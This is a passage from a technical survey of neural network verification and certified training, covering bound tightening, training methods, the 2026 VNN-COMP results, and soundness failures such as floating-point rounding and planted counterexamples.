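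A verifier can also tighten a bound without splitting, by adding a cutting plane. This is a linear inequality that every real output of the network satisfies but some points of the over-approximation do not. One example is h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 1, the joint bound on the two ReLUs from the previous section. It enters the bound as a split does, with a multiplier w ≥ 0:

m ≥ 2.5 − h1 − h2 + w(h1 + h2 − x1 − 1).

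With w = 1, the hidden neurons cancel and leave 1.5 − x1, which is at least 0.5, so one inequality replaces both splits.

Useful cutting planes are harder to find in a large network. Ladner and colleagues list two methods that α,β-CROWN uses, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS. GCP-CROWN extends bound propagation to handle general cutting planes, and BICCOS derives its cutting planes from cases the search has already proved.

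NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, also reuses what it has proved, but as logical rules called clauses. Like Planet, it uses a satisfiability solver to choose which ReLUs are on or off. It then uses an over-approximation of the network to check whether that combination can contain a counterexample. If this shows that it cannot, NeuralSAT records a clause that excludes the combination. A clause about three neurons rules out an eighth of all on/off patterns. The basic β-CROWN algorithm does not record why a proved case contains no counterexample, so it may repeat much the same proof in another branch.

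NeuralSAT's developers also say that it needs no tuning for individual benchmarks. This is a practical advantage because the best bounds, batch size and branching rule can vary with the network.

### Zonotopes and star sets

The same loop works with other abstract domains. PyRAT, developed at the French research agency CEA, bounds the outputs with zonotopes. It splits on inputs for small networks and on neurons for larger ReLU networks. Its developers state that it is complete for ReLU networks, as reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

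AI2 usually had to add points when it cut a zonotope in two. The verifier nnenum, from Stony Brook University, avoids this with star sets. A star set resembles a zonotope but can also hold linear constraints on its noise symbols. For the two-input network, x1 = e1 and x2 = e2, so the half of the square with z1 ≥ 0 is the same set with the added constraint e1 + e2 ≥ 0. This split is exact, but finding a neuron's range now requires solving a linear program. To limit the number of these programs, nnenum also uses shapes that take less computation, including zonotopes and bounds similar to DeepPoly's.

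### Clipping

α,β-CROWN's speed depends on leaving most neuron ranges as they were at the start, even after many splits have shrunk the set of possible inputs. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, found a cheaper way to update them. It relies on linear inequalities that the verifier has already computed, from its splits and from its bound on the margin.

The simpler of their two algorithms, relaxed clipping, shrinks the input box. On the two-input network, the initial linear bound is m ≥ 0.5 − x1, which is positive wherever x1 is below 0.5. That part of the square is already proved, so any counterexample must have x1 between 0.5 and 1. On this smaller box, z1 and z2 each range from −0.5 to 2 instead of −2 to 2, and the upper line for each ReLU becomes h ≤ 0.8z + 0.4. The new bound is

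m ≥ 2.5 − 0.8(z1 + z2) − 0.8 = 1.7 − 1.6x1,

which is at least 0.1. Clipping therefore proves this network robust without any split.

But a box can't represent every constraint. The half of the square with z1 ≤ 0 is a triangle that still touches all four sides, so the smallest box around it is the whole square. Complete clipping uses the constraint itself, through a multiplier like β, to tighten the range of each neuron. With one constraint, the best multiplier is either zero or a value at which some input's coefficient becomes zero. In the earlier example with 1 − x1 − 0.5x2, the coefficients become zero at β = 1 and β = 0.5, so the verifier can find the best bound by checking those two values and zero, without gradient ascent. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time.

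Zhou and colleagues report that complete clipping took 0.0028 seconds per round, while Gurobi, stopped after ten iterations, took 2.47 seconds with similar accuracy. Relaxed clipping needs even less computation. For a network with layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, recomputing all the bounds from scratch can take 10 seconds per case, while re-evaluating the stored formulas on the smaller box takes 0.3 seconds.

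Clipping reduced the number of cases by up to 96%. The time saved may be smaller, because clipping adds some work to each case. In the report by Kaulen and colleagues, the developers of α,β-CROWN say clipping cut total running time by over 50% on one group of problems, which involve proving that a system controlled by a neural network is stable.

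## Training networks to be provably robust

Ordinary training lowers the loss at the training images, and adversarial training lowers it at the points an attack reaches, but neither optimises the bounds a verifier computes. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) report in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* that after adversarial training, a verifier can usually certify only a small share of images, whichever fast bound it uses. Similarly, one adversarial update at ε = 1.3 made the two-input network robust but raised its interval bound only from −2.7 to −2.29.

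Certified training puts the bound into the loss. Eric Wong and Zico Kolter trained networks this way in 2018. For each wrong class i, their method computes Bᵢ, a lower bound on the correct class's lead over class i anywhere within the budget. The training loss is the cross-entropy the network would have if its leads were exactly that small:

L_cert = log(1 + e^(−B₁) + e^(−B₂) + … + e^(−Bₖ)).

No allowed perturbation can produce a higher loss than L_cert. If L_cert is below 0.69, every Bᵢ is positive and the network is provably robust at that training image. L_cert is a formula in the weights, so backpropagation can compute its gradient and training can proceed as usual.

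Wong and Kolter used the dual bound that coincides with DeepZ's. On the two-input network at ε = 1, it gives a margin of at least −0.5, so L_cert is 0.97, while the true worst-case loss is 0.47. Training with linear bounds of this kind is also slow. Computing the ranges of the neurons in each layer requires a pass back through all earlier layers, so the work grows with the square of the depth.

### Training on intervals

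Interval bound propagation (IBP) needs far less computation than linear bounds. Gowal and colleagues combined it with the ordinary loss L(x):

κ · L(x) + (1 − κ) · L_IBP(x, ε),

where L_IBP is L_cert computed from interval bounds. Training starts with κ = 1 and a tiny ε. Over hundreds of passes through the data, ε rises to its final value and κ falls to 0. The gradual start matters because the intervals of an untrained deep network widen at every layer, and at the full budget the loss would be dominated by that width. At ε = 0 the interval bound equals the margin, so L_IBP is the ordinary loss.

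On the two-input network at ε = 1, the interval bound is −1.5 and L_IBP is 1.70. Suppose training again adjusts only the constant b and the weights w1 and w2, with a learning rate of 0.1. One update raises b from 2.5 to 2.58 and lowers both weights from 1 to 0.84, which raises the bound to −0.76. After two more updates, the weights are down to 0.59 and the bound is 0.33, which proves the network robust. The network was already robust at ε = 1 before training, so training shrank the weights only to make the bound positive. In an image classifier, such shrinkage reduces accuracy.

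CROWN-IBP, which Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2020, reduces the looseness at moderate cost. It uses intervals for the hidden neurons and back-substitution only for the final margin, so the work grows in proportion to the depth. Its loss is

κ · L(x) + (1 − κ) · L_cert, with each B = β · B_CROWN + (1 − β) · B_IBP.

A weighted average of two lower bounds is also a lower bound, so the loss stays sound for any β between 0 and 1. In the published method, β falls from 1 to 0, so training ends with plain interval bounds. For the two-input network at ε = 1, β = 0.5 gives a bound of −1, halfway between the two bounds being averaged.

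### Mixing attacks with bounds

Interval bounds are at the core of all the recent leading methods, according to Melis and colleagues, but those methods no longer apply them at full strength. SABR, which Mark Niklas Müller and colleagues introduced in 2023, propagates only a small box around a point that PGD has found:

L_IBP(x̃, τε), with τ between 0 and 1.

The centre x̃ is the point where the attack ends, moved inwards if necessary to keep the small box within the budget. At ε = 1 and τ = 0.2, if an attack on the two-input network ends at (1, 0.1), the centre is (0.8, 0.1). The box then covers x1 from 0.6 to 1 and x2 from −0.1 to 0.3, and the interval bound is 0.1 instead of −1.5. For a CIFAR-10 image, a box with τ = 0.2 fills only about 1 part in 10²¹⁴⁷ of the allowed volume, so SABR relies on the attack to put the box where the margin is lowest.

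De Palma and co-authors proposed MTL-IBP in 2024. It keeps the full box but gives it less weight:

α · L_IBP(x, ε) + (1 − α) · L(x_adv),

where x_adv is the attacked image. At α = 0 this is adversarial training, and at α = 1 it is interval training. The following table compares the losses on the two-input network at ε = 1, for an attack that ends at (1, 0.1).

| Training loss | Margin or bound used | Loss |
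|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.5 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Wong and Kolter | −0.5 | 0.97 |
| IBP, κ = 0 | −1.5 | 1.70 |
| CROWN-IBP, κ = 0, β = 0.5 | −1 | 1.31 |
| SABR, τ = 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.64 |
| MTL-IBP, α = 0.1 | 0.5 and −1.5 | 0.60 |

SABR and MTL-IBP give the closest overestimates of the true worst-case loss of 0.47, but neither is guaranteed to overestimate it, because the attack they use may miss the worst point. A low training loss therefore does not prove that the network is robust. A separate, sound verifier certifies the finished network, so the certificates hold even if the training loss underestimates the worst case.

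### Why looser bounds can train better networks

Jovanović's team trained the same networks with five different bounds and found that tighter bounds gave worse results, even though a tighter bound certifies more images on a given network. They measured tightness on an ordinarily trained MNIST network, as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against budget. The "continuous" and "sensitive" columns contain their explanation, and the last two columns give certified accuracy after training with each bound.

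| Bound used in training | Tightness | Continuous | Sensitive | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | yes | no | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| Symbolic intervals (as in ReluVal) | 1.76 | no | no | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP, β = 1 throughout | 2.15 | no | yes | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ (Wong and Kolter's bound) | 3.00 | yes | yes | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN or DeepPoly | 3.36 | no | yes | 70.2% | out of memory |

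Gradient descent found worse weights with symbolic intervals than with plain intervals, even though symbolic intervals give strictly tighter bounds on every network. The cause has to be the optimisation, because the best possible weights for the tighter bound certify at least as many images as the best possible weights for the looser one.

One obstacle is that some bounds jump as the weights change. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with one neuron, whose output is h + 1, where h = ReLU(z), z = x + w and x is between −1 and 1. When w is zero or slightly negative, DeepPoly's area rule uses the lower line h ≥ 0, and the lower bound on the output is 1. When w is slightly positive, the rule uses h ≥ z instead, and the bound drops to w, which is almost 0. The slope on either side does not reflect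 this drop. Plain intervals give 1, the exact minimum, on both sides.

DeepZ's bound is continuous but highly sensitive to the weights. Its slope λ = u/(u − l) has weights in both the numerator and the denominator, and these fractions multiply and accumulate from layer to layer. Jovanović and colleagues shifted the first-layer weights by a distance δ and studied how complex the output bound could be as a function of δ. For intervals, the function is piecewise linear. For DeepZ, it can be a ratio of polynomials of degree up to 2 · 3ᴮ · Mᴮ⁺¹, where M is the number of neurons per layer and B is one less than the number of hidden layers. With two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, that limit is 60,000. This is a worst case, but a function of high degree can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

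The same researchers also loosened interval bounds on purpose. They widened each neuron's range by an amount, up to ω, that jumped as the weights changed, and varied the number of jumps while keeping the looseness about the same. At ω = 1, certified accuracy on MNIST was 81.8% with the fewest jumps, 79.0% with 300 times as many and 57.0% with 1,000 times as many. At ω = 0.01, the jumps were tiny and their number made almost no difference. This is fairly direct evidence that large discontinuities harm training.

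The order of the other bounds is harder to explain. The CROWN-IBP bound is discontinuous and sensitive, but it trained better networks than DeepZ, which is sensitive but continuous. Changing a bound to improve one property usually made another worse. For example, making DeepPoly always use h ≥ z removed the jump from switching lines but created a new one where the neuron turns off. None of the modified bounds beat plain intervals.

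Balauca and his co-authors tested the explanation by smoothing the loss instead of changing the bound. They replaced the loss at each set of weights with its average over small random changes to those weights, which removes jumps and flattens shallow local minima. A version that needs less computation averages the gradients of two copies of the network with randomly shifted weights. On a small MNIST network at a budget of 0.1, it raised certified accuracy from 90.04% to 91.88% with DeepPoly's bound and from 88.76% to 90.71% with CROWN-IBP's. With interval bounds, whose loss was already smooth, certified accuracy fell from 91.23% to 90.46%. The same complete verifier checked all these networks, so the differences come from training, not from the bound used for the final proof.

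Smoothed DeepPoly training also did better on a CIFAR-10 network with 1.25 million parameters at 2/255, reaching 59.34% certified accuracy compared with 56.36% for MTL-IBP. At 8/255, on a smaller network, ordinary interval training still did better, reaching 25.72% compared with 22.19% for DeepPoly with a more computationally intensive form of smoothing. Balauca and colleagues suggest that large perturbation budgets require the strong regularisation that intervals impose, but accept that the paradox may have other causes too. DeepPoly's bounds also take too much computation to train networks as large as those with the record results.

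### Comparing the methods on equal terms

Published results for these methods are hard to compare because each paper used its own settings and its own balance between clean and certified accuracy. For CTBench, Mao and colleagues reimplemented the methods in one library and tried up to 250 combinations of settings to find good ones. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, then ran 300 automated trials per method and test setting to map the whole range of trade-offs. The table shows CTBench's CIFAR-10 results beside a comparable point from that search.

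| L∞ budget | Method | CTBench: clean | CTBench: certified | Retuned: clean | Retuned: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 69.18% | 55.99% |
| 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 67.60% | 57.11% | 76.33% | 60.94% |
| 2/255 | SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 80.15% | 64.44% |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 79.87% | 64.54% |
| 8/255 | IBP | 48.51% | 35.28% | 50.98% | 35.35% |
| 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 48.25% | 32.59% | 52.47% | 34.41% |
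| 8/255 | SABR | 52.71% | 35.34% | 56.06% | 34.26% |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 35.41% | 54.18% | 35.27% |

At a perturbation limit of 2/255, training on both attacks and bounds raised certified accuracy by about eight points over training on interval bounds alone. At 8/255 it gained almost nothing. In CTBench, the 2024 method certified 0.13 points more than the 2018 method, though its clean accuracy was nearly six points higher. After retuning, much of that clean-accuracy advantage also disappeared.

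CROWN-IBP's gains at 2/255 show how much tuning matters. Later papers had dropped the gradual shift from the ordinary loss to the certified one, and Kaulen and colleagues found that restoring it was important for both CROWN-IBP and IBP. The effect was even larger on TinyImageNet, where SABR's certified accuracy rose from 20.96% in CTBench to as much as 28.86%.

All these figures are probably somewhat too high, because researchers commonly tune settings on the test set. Kaulen's team did the same to keep their figures comparable. When they held back a fifth of the training images for tuning instead, every method did worse at 2/255, though some of that drop may come from having fewer images to train on.

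### The gap at 8/255

Ladner and colleagues' report on the 2026 verification competition gives results for six networks trained with MTL-IBP. The verifier α,β-CROWN was run on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. CNN-7 is a convolutional network with seven layers.

| Test setting (L∞) | Network | Clean | Certified | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
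| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 did not finish. Not all of the certified figures are the highest reported. Kaulen's search found a TinyImageNet network with 30.67% certified accuracy, though its clean accuracy was about two points lower.

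The best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network has a robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255, 38 percentage points above the 35.49% in the third row. Loose proofs, attacks that fail to find existing adversarial examples, and weaker networks could each contribute to that gap.

Loose proofs directly explain very little of it. The verifier is complete, so apart from the images it left unfinished, every image it did not certify was misclassified or has an adversarial example. The certified network's true robust accuracy therefore lies between 35.49% and 36.83%. At 2/255 the uncertainty is larger, and the wide network's true robust accuracy lies between 60.28% and 74.61%.

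The 73.71% could be too high if the attacks missed some adversarial examples, but they would need to have missed them on about 37% of all test images to close the gap. In Tjeng and colleagues' exact checks on small MNIST networks, robust accuracy measured with PGD alone was less than ten points too high. A ten-point error here would still leave a gap of about 27 points. Nobody can rule out a larger error, because no verifier can handle the leading network.

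Most of the gap, then, very probably comes from the certified network being a weaker classifier. It classifies only 57.19% of unaltered images correctly, against 93.68% for the adversarially trained network, a difference nearly as large as the gap. Certified training is only part of the reason, because the adversarially trained network is also much larger and learned from 300 million generated images. In De Palma's experiments at the same perturbation budget, without training on that scale, accuracy under AutoAttack was less than five points lower after certified training than after adversarial training.

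It is unclear whether certified training could benefit similarly from scale. Widening CNN-7 did not help at 8/255, and at 2/255 it more than doubled the share of unfinished checks. Loose bounds may also hurt indirectly, since a network trained to keep its intervals narrow has less freedom to fit the images.

Longer verification runs seem unlikely to change the results much. Kaulen and colleagues cut the time limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 seconds to 100 and found the same set of best trade-offs. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, this reduced the total verification time from 1,311 hours to 208.

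### Guarantees without bounding each layer

Randomized smoothing certifies a network without analysing its internals. In the version that Jeremy Cohen and colleagues published in 2019, the classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image and returns the most common answer. If the top class has probability at least p_A under the noise and every other class at most p_B, no change with an L2 size below R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)) can alter that answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 90% and p_B = 10%, the radius is 0.32. The probabilities have to be estimated by sampling, so the guarantee is probabilistic. A typical test uses 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepts a 0.1% chance that the certificate is wrong. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the radius at σ = 0.25 is only about 0.95, less than the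 1.74 needed to cover an L∞ limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 with an L2 guarantee. More noise extends the radius but makes the images harder to classify. The method needs many runs of the network for every prediction, but it works with any architecture. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, describes interval and linear bounds as having been restricted to a few types of network until very recently.

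Other researchers build networks whose Lipschitz constant is small by design. If each layer's weight matrix preserves distances and the nonlinear function between layers never increases them, the network has a constant of at most K = 1, compared with a bound of about 790,000 for AlexNet. Many of these networks replace the ReLU with a function that sorts neuron outputs in pairs, because sorting discards no values. With K = 1, the safe L2 radius is the margin divided by √2, so a margin above 0.71 covers the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5, and one run of the network can certify an image. L∞-distance networks apply the same idea to the L∞ norm. Each neuron outputs the L∞ distance between its inputs and its weights, which changes by at most ε when no input changes by more than ε, so a margin above 2ε proves robustness. These guarantees are deterministic and quick to compute, but the constraints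 limit what a network can learn, and Jovanović and colleagues note that L∞-distance networks are also difficult to optimise.

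## Verifier competitions and wrong answers

Developers who compare verifiers often take their rivals' running times from earlier papers, which used other machines and time limits. Tjeng and colleagues did this for Reluplex, and the β-CROWN paper did it for most of its rivals. The organisers of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), which began in 2020, now avoid this problem by running every verifier themselves.

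### How the 2026 competition worked

Each test case, called an instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Networks are stored in ONNX, a widely used file format, and properties in VNN-LIB, a language for describing the counterexample to look for. A verifier returns "sat" if it finds a counterexample, "unsat" if it proves that none exists, and "unknown" otherwise. Teams choose one of three cloud machines that cost the same to rent, two of which have a GPU. In 2026, ten of the 13 verifiers ran on the same GPU machine.

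The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. A correct answer earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 150, and an "unknown" or a timeout scored zero. A guess therefore gained points on average only if its chance of avoiding the penalty was above 93.75%. The organisers then rescaled each benchmark so that the best verifier got 100 points, so the highest possible total was 2,400. As a result, each of the 12 instances in the smallest benchmark counted 90 times as much as each of the 1,080 in the largest.

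Ladner and colleagues report these results:

| Verifier | Score | Solved | Counterexamples | Proofs | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,182 | 1,982 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,161 | 1,947 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,093 | 1,586 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 998 | 1,639 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 963 | 1,028 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 898 | 878 | 1 |
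| Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 1,022 | 1,026 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 1,045 | 632 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 1,007 | 544 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 759 | 799 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 695 | 683 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 355 | 204 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 254 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN had also won in 2025, according to Kaulen and colleagues. Wrong answers decided third place. If NeuralSAT had answered "unknown" in the 94 cases it got wrong, it would have scored about 1,866 and finished ahead of PyRAT.

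Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University developed Vibecheck, a new verifier that they call "vibe-coded", meaning that a language model wrote the code from their instructions. They used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, mostly with the model Opus 4.8, over two months. Vibecheck combines known methods, including zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and optimised ReLU slopes, with a GPU-based splitting procedure that they think may be new. The same group's older verifier, nnenum, finished eleventh. Vibecheck gave no wrong answers, which is encouraging, but the organisers can catch a false proof only if another verifier finds a counterexample.

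### What a simple verifier already solves

Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, built SuperSimple as a baseline that uses basic methods. It runs PGD to look for a counterexample, then tries to prove the property with CROWN's linear bounds, and finally optimises the slopes of those bounds. It never splits a problem into cases, and it ran on the machine without a GPU.

It solved 46% of the instances. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs, so the more elaborate methods matter mainly for proofs. More than half of its correct answers came from one benchmark, SafeNLP, which tests very small sentence classifiers. Without SafeNLP, it solved 32% of the instances.

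On a benchmark of malware classifiers, SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 instances and α,β-CROWN solved all 150, so that benchmark no longer separates good verifiers from basic ones. SuperSimple proved no instances on the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks, where α,β-CROWN proved 127 and 139. By design, those two benchmarks exclude every instance that plain CROWN could prove.

### Network size and difficulty

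The competition's networks range from a few hundred parameters to 138 million, but size is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Inputs | Instances | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeNLP | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 1,080 | 823 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 | 92 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
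| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 160 | 33 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN solved every instance for VGG16, the largest network, but some of those properties let only a single pixel change. With so little freedom in the input, most of the network's neurons stay on or stay off, and the verifier has few cases to consider. Other properties in the set let every pixel change. With only 18 instances, the result says little about VGG16's certified accuracy on ImageNet.

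The vision transformers have about 2,000 times fewer parameters than VGG16, yet α,β-CROWN solved only 123 of their 200 instances. Every pixel value can change in these instances, though by at most 1/255, and attention layers are hard to bound tightly. The transformers have two or three layers and about 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and are much smaller than any in practical use.

Progress is easier to see on ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark. The competition allowed 116 seconds for each of the 186 ACAS Xu queries, and α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved them all. The queries include property 7, on which Reluplex timed out in 2017.

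A benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers was much harder. Its networks round their weights, and often their internal values, to +1 or −1, so gradients are little help in finding counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 instances, Vibecheck for 22 and PyRAT for one. No verifier proved any instance robust.

### Filtered benchmarks and tuned verifiers

The share of instances a verifier solves depends heavily on how they were chosen. One benchmark uses the six MTL-IBP networks from the previous section. α,β-CROWN had settled 95% of the queries from the full test sets on these networks, but in the competition it solved only 38 of the benchmark's 60 instances, or 63%. Kaulen had selected the 60 by how long α,β-CROWN took on them, and it had already timed out on three in ten.

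Other proposers removed easy instances. For the vision transformers, they discarded images for which PGD found an adversarial example and images that a simple bound could already certify. The Relusplitter benchmark contains networks that its developers rewrote to make more neurons unstable without changing the function the network computes. The share of instances a verifier solves, such as α,β-CROWN's 94% overall, is therefore not comparable with a certified accuracy.

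Tuning also affects the ranking. Teams can study the proposed benchmarks before they submit and choose their verifier's settings. NNV's developers pick a different approach for each benchmark, while NeuralSAT's use the same settings throughout. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24 benchmarks. In one of these, on the stability of a drone controller, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 instances and no other verifier solved more than nine. Vibecheck's result suggests that the benchmark doesn't suit only its proposers' verifier, but these scores don't show how well either verifier would do on an unfamiliar problem with default settings. Ladner and colleagues include less tuning among their ideas for future competitions.

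### What counts as a wrong answer

For most instances, nobody knows the correct answer in advance. When verifiers return conflicting results, the organisers check the counterexample from the verifier that reported a violation by running the network on it. If the counterexample is valid, every verifier that reported a proof loses 150 points. If it is missing or invalid, the verifier that reported the violation loses 150 points.

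The counts in the results table therefore mix false proofs, which make a verifier unsound, with faulty counterexamples, which do not. Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. ACT's three wrong answers on ACAS Xu were also invalid counterexamples, since other verifiers proved those properties. Most of the other errors were on SafeNLP, which accounted for 86 of NeuralSAT's 94 wrong answers and 54 of nnenum's 58. This suggests a few repeated faults rather than many separate ones.

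The counts also exclude every false proof for which no verifier found a counterexample. SobolBox, for example, samples a network's inputs, searches for the highest and lowest outputs, and answers "unsat" if none of the outputs it found violates the property. Attacks work the same way, and SobolBox's developer describes its "unsat" answers as "high-confidence but unsound". It still received full credit for 204 of these answers and the maximum score on two benchmarks.

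The vision-transformer results are the most doubtful. ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 and Vibecheck 111. On the CIFAR-100 networks, ACT had proved only 35 instances, while α,β-CROWN had proved 127. No verifier found a counterexample to any of ACT's 200 answers, but the proposers had already removed the images for which PGD could find one, so a false proof would probably have gone unnoticed. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a precedent on a vision-transformer benchmark from the 2023 competition. Marabou claimed to have proved every instance, but the claim later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver that it used.

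### When rounding breaks a proof

A verifier can also be wrong without a programming error. Most verifiers treat a network as a function of real numbers, but computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic. This usually stores each number in 32 bits, or about seven significant digits, and rounds after every operation. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, note that the result can therefore depend on the order of operations, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c).

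The two-input network can be rewritten to make the effect large. Suppose its last layer adds a constant C = 16,777,216 and subtracts it again at the end:

m = (((2.5 + C) − h1) − h2) − C.

Over the real numbers C cancels, so the smallest margin at ε = 1 is still 0.5 and every earlier proof of robustness holds. But from C to 2C, the 32-bit format can store only even whole numbers. At the input (1, 0), where both hidden neurons output 1, a computer gets:

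| Step | Result before rounding | Stored result |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 + C | 16,777,218.5 | 16,777,218 |
| subtract h1 | 16,777,217 | 16,777,216 |
| subtract h2 | 16,777,215 | 16,777,215 |
| subtract C | −1 | −1 |

The program computes a margin of −1 instead of 0.5 and misclassifies the input. It classifies (0, 0) correctly, with a margin of 2. The program therefore has an adversarial example inside a region where a complete verifier has proved that none exists.

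In 2021, Dániel Zombori and colleagues used large numbers in a similar way to fool Tjeng and colleagues' mixed-integer verifier. They hid a backdoor in a network, so that a particular pattern in the image changed the network's answer, and the verifier still certified the network as robust. A year earlier, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard had shown that ordinary trained networks are also affected. They adjusted images until the smallest margin within the budget was almost zero, and then found adversarial examples that a complete verifier had ruled out.

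Rounding errors in an ordinary network are usually tiny, so they can invalidate a proof only where the true margin is also tiny. Few test images have margins that small, so rounding probably changes certified accuracy little. The risk is greater for someone who receives a network from an untrusted source, because its weights may have been chosen to exploit rounding.

A verifier can solve the problem by rounding every bound outwards, as DeepZ does, and performing the same operations in the same order as the deployed program. Its bounds then contain every value the program can compute. In the example above, they would include the margin of −1, so the verifier would not certify the network. This method requires control over every operation, which is difficult on a GPU. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness only on a CPU, and Ladner and colleagues list it among the verifiers that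 ran on the GPU machine in 2026.

### Counterexamples close to the limit

Rounding also affects counterexamples. A point that one program classifies as a violation can have a slightly positive margin when another program runs the same network. Earlier competitions therefore accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance. But with this tolerance, two contradictory answers could both count as correct, because a network can be robust within the exact budget and have an adversarial example just outside it.

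For 2026 the organisers required a counterexample's input to lie exactly within the budget. They then ran the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime on a CPU. If the output violated the property exactly, the counterexample was correct, and any verifier that had reported a proof lost points. If the output missed a violation by no more than 0.0001, the verifier that submitted the counterexample still got full points, but its answer couldn't be used to penalise the others.

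On the original two-input network with ε = 1.24999, for example, the smallest margin is 0.00002, so the network is robust. A verifier that proves this gets 10 points, but so does one that reports (1.24999, 0) as a counterexample, because the margin there is within 0.0001 of zero. Contradictory answers can still both earn points, but the organisers no longer treat the near-miss as proof that the first verifier is wrong. They call the rule a compromise, since even the reference program rounds numbers.

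### Hidden counterexamples

Testing soundness directly requires instances with known answers, which the competition's SAT ReLU benchmark provides. Its networks encode random 3-SAT formulas, much as in the proof that verification is NP-hard, and the benchmark's creator knows which formulas have a solution. Four verifiers, including α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, answered all 100 instances correctly. SuperSimple got 14 wrong and CORA got one wrong.

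Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench from networks that look more like ordinary classifiers. They plant a counterexample during training and try to hide it from attacks, because most verifiers run an attack before they attempt a proof. If the attack finds the counterexample, the code that computes the bounds never runs, and any bug in it goes undetected.

For half of the inputs, they choose a random perturbation within the budget and a random wrong label. Training then pursues two goals at once. One part of the loss makes the network give the wrong label at the planted point:

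max(0, λ − lead),

where "lead" is the wrong class's score minus the correct class's score. Once the wrong class leads by λ, this part is zero and stops pushing. The usual cross-entropy loss would keep increasing the lead, which makes the point easier for an attack to find. The other part is adversarial training, which makes the network robust everywhere else.

The two goals conflict, and training did not converge at first because each new adversarial example undid what the network had learned from earlier ones. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained on the perturbations from several recent rounds together. After training, they ran a stronger attack and discarded every planted point that it found, along with any that the network classified correctly. They planted no counterexamples for the other inputs, so that developers can't assume that every instance has one.

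The resulting benchmark contains 26 networks, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, with 206 hidden counterexamples. A verifier that claims a proof for any of those 206 instances must be wrong. The tests exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. All three use methods with published soundness proofs, but those proofs don't cover the thousands of lines of code that implement the methods.

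The 2026 competition used a new set of 60 instances proposed by the α,β-CROWN team. SuperSimple's plain PGD, a basic attack, found none of the counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN found 45 and Vibecheck found 39. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers and α,β-CROWN gave one, its only error in the main track. Because of that error, α,β-CROWN did not place first on this benchmark, although it solved 59 instances and Vibecheck solved 53.

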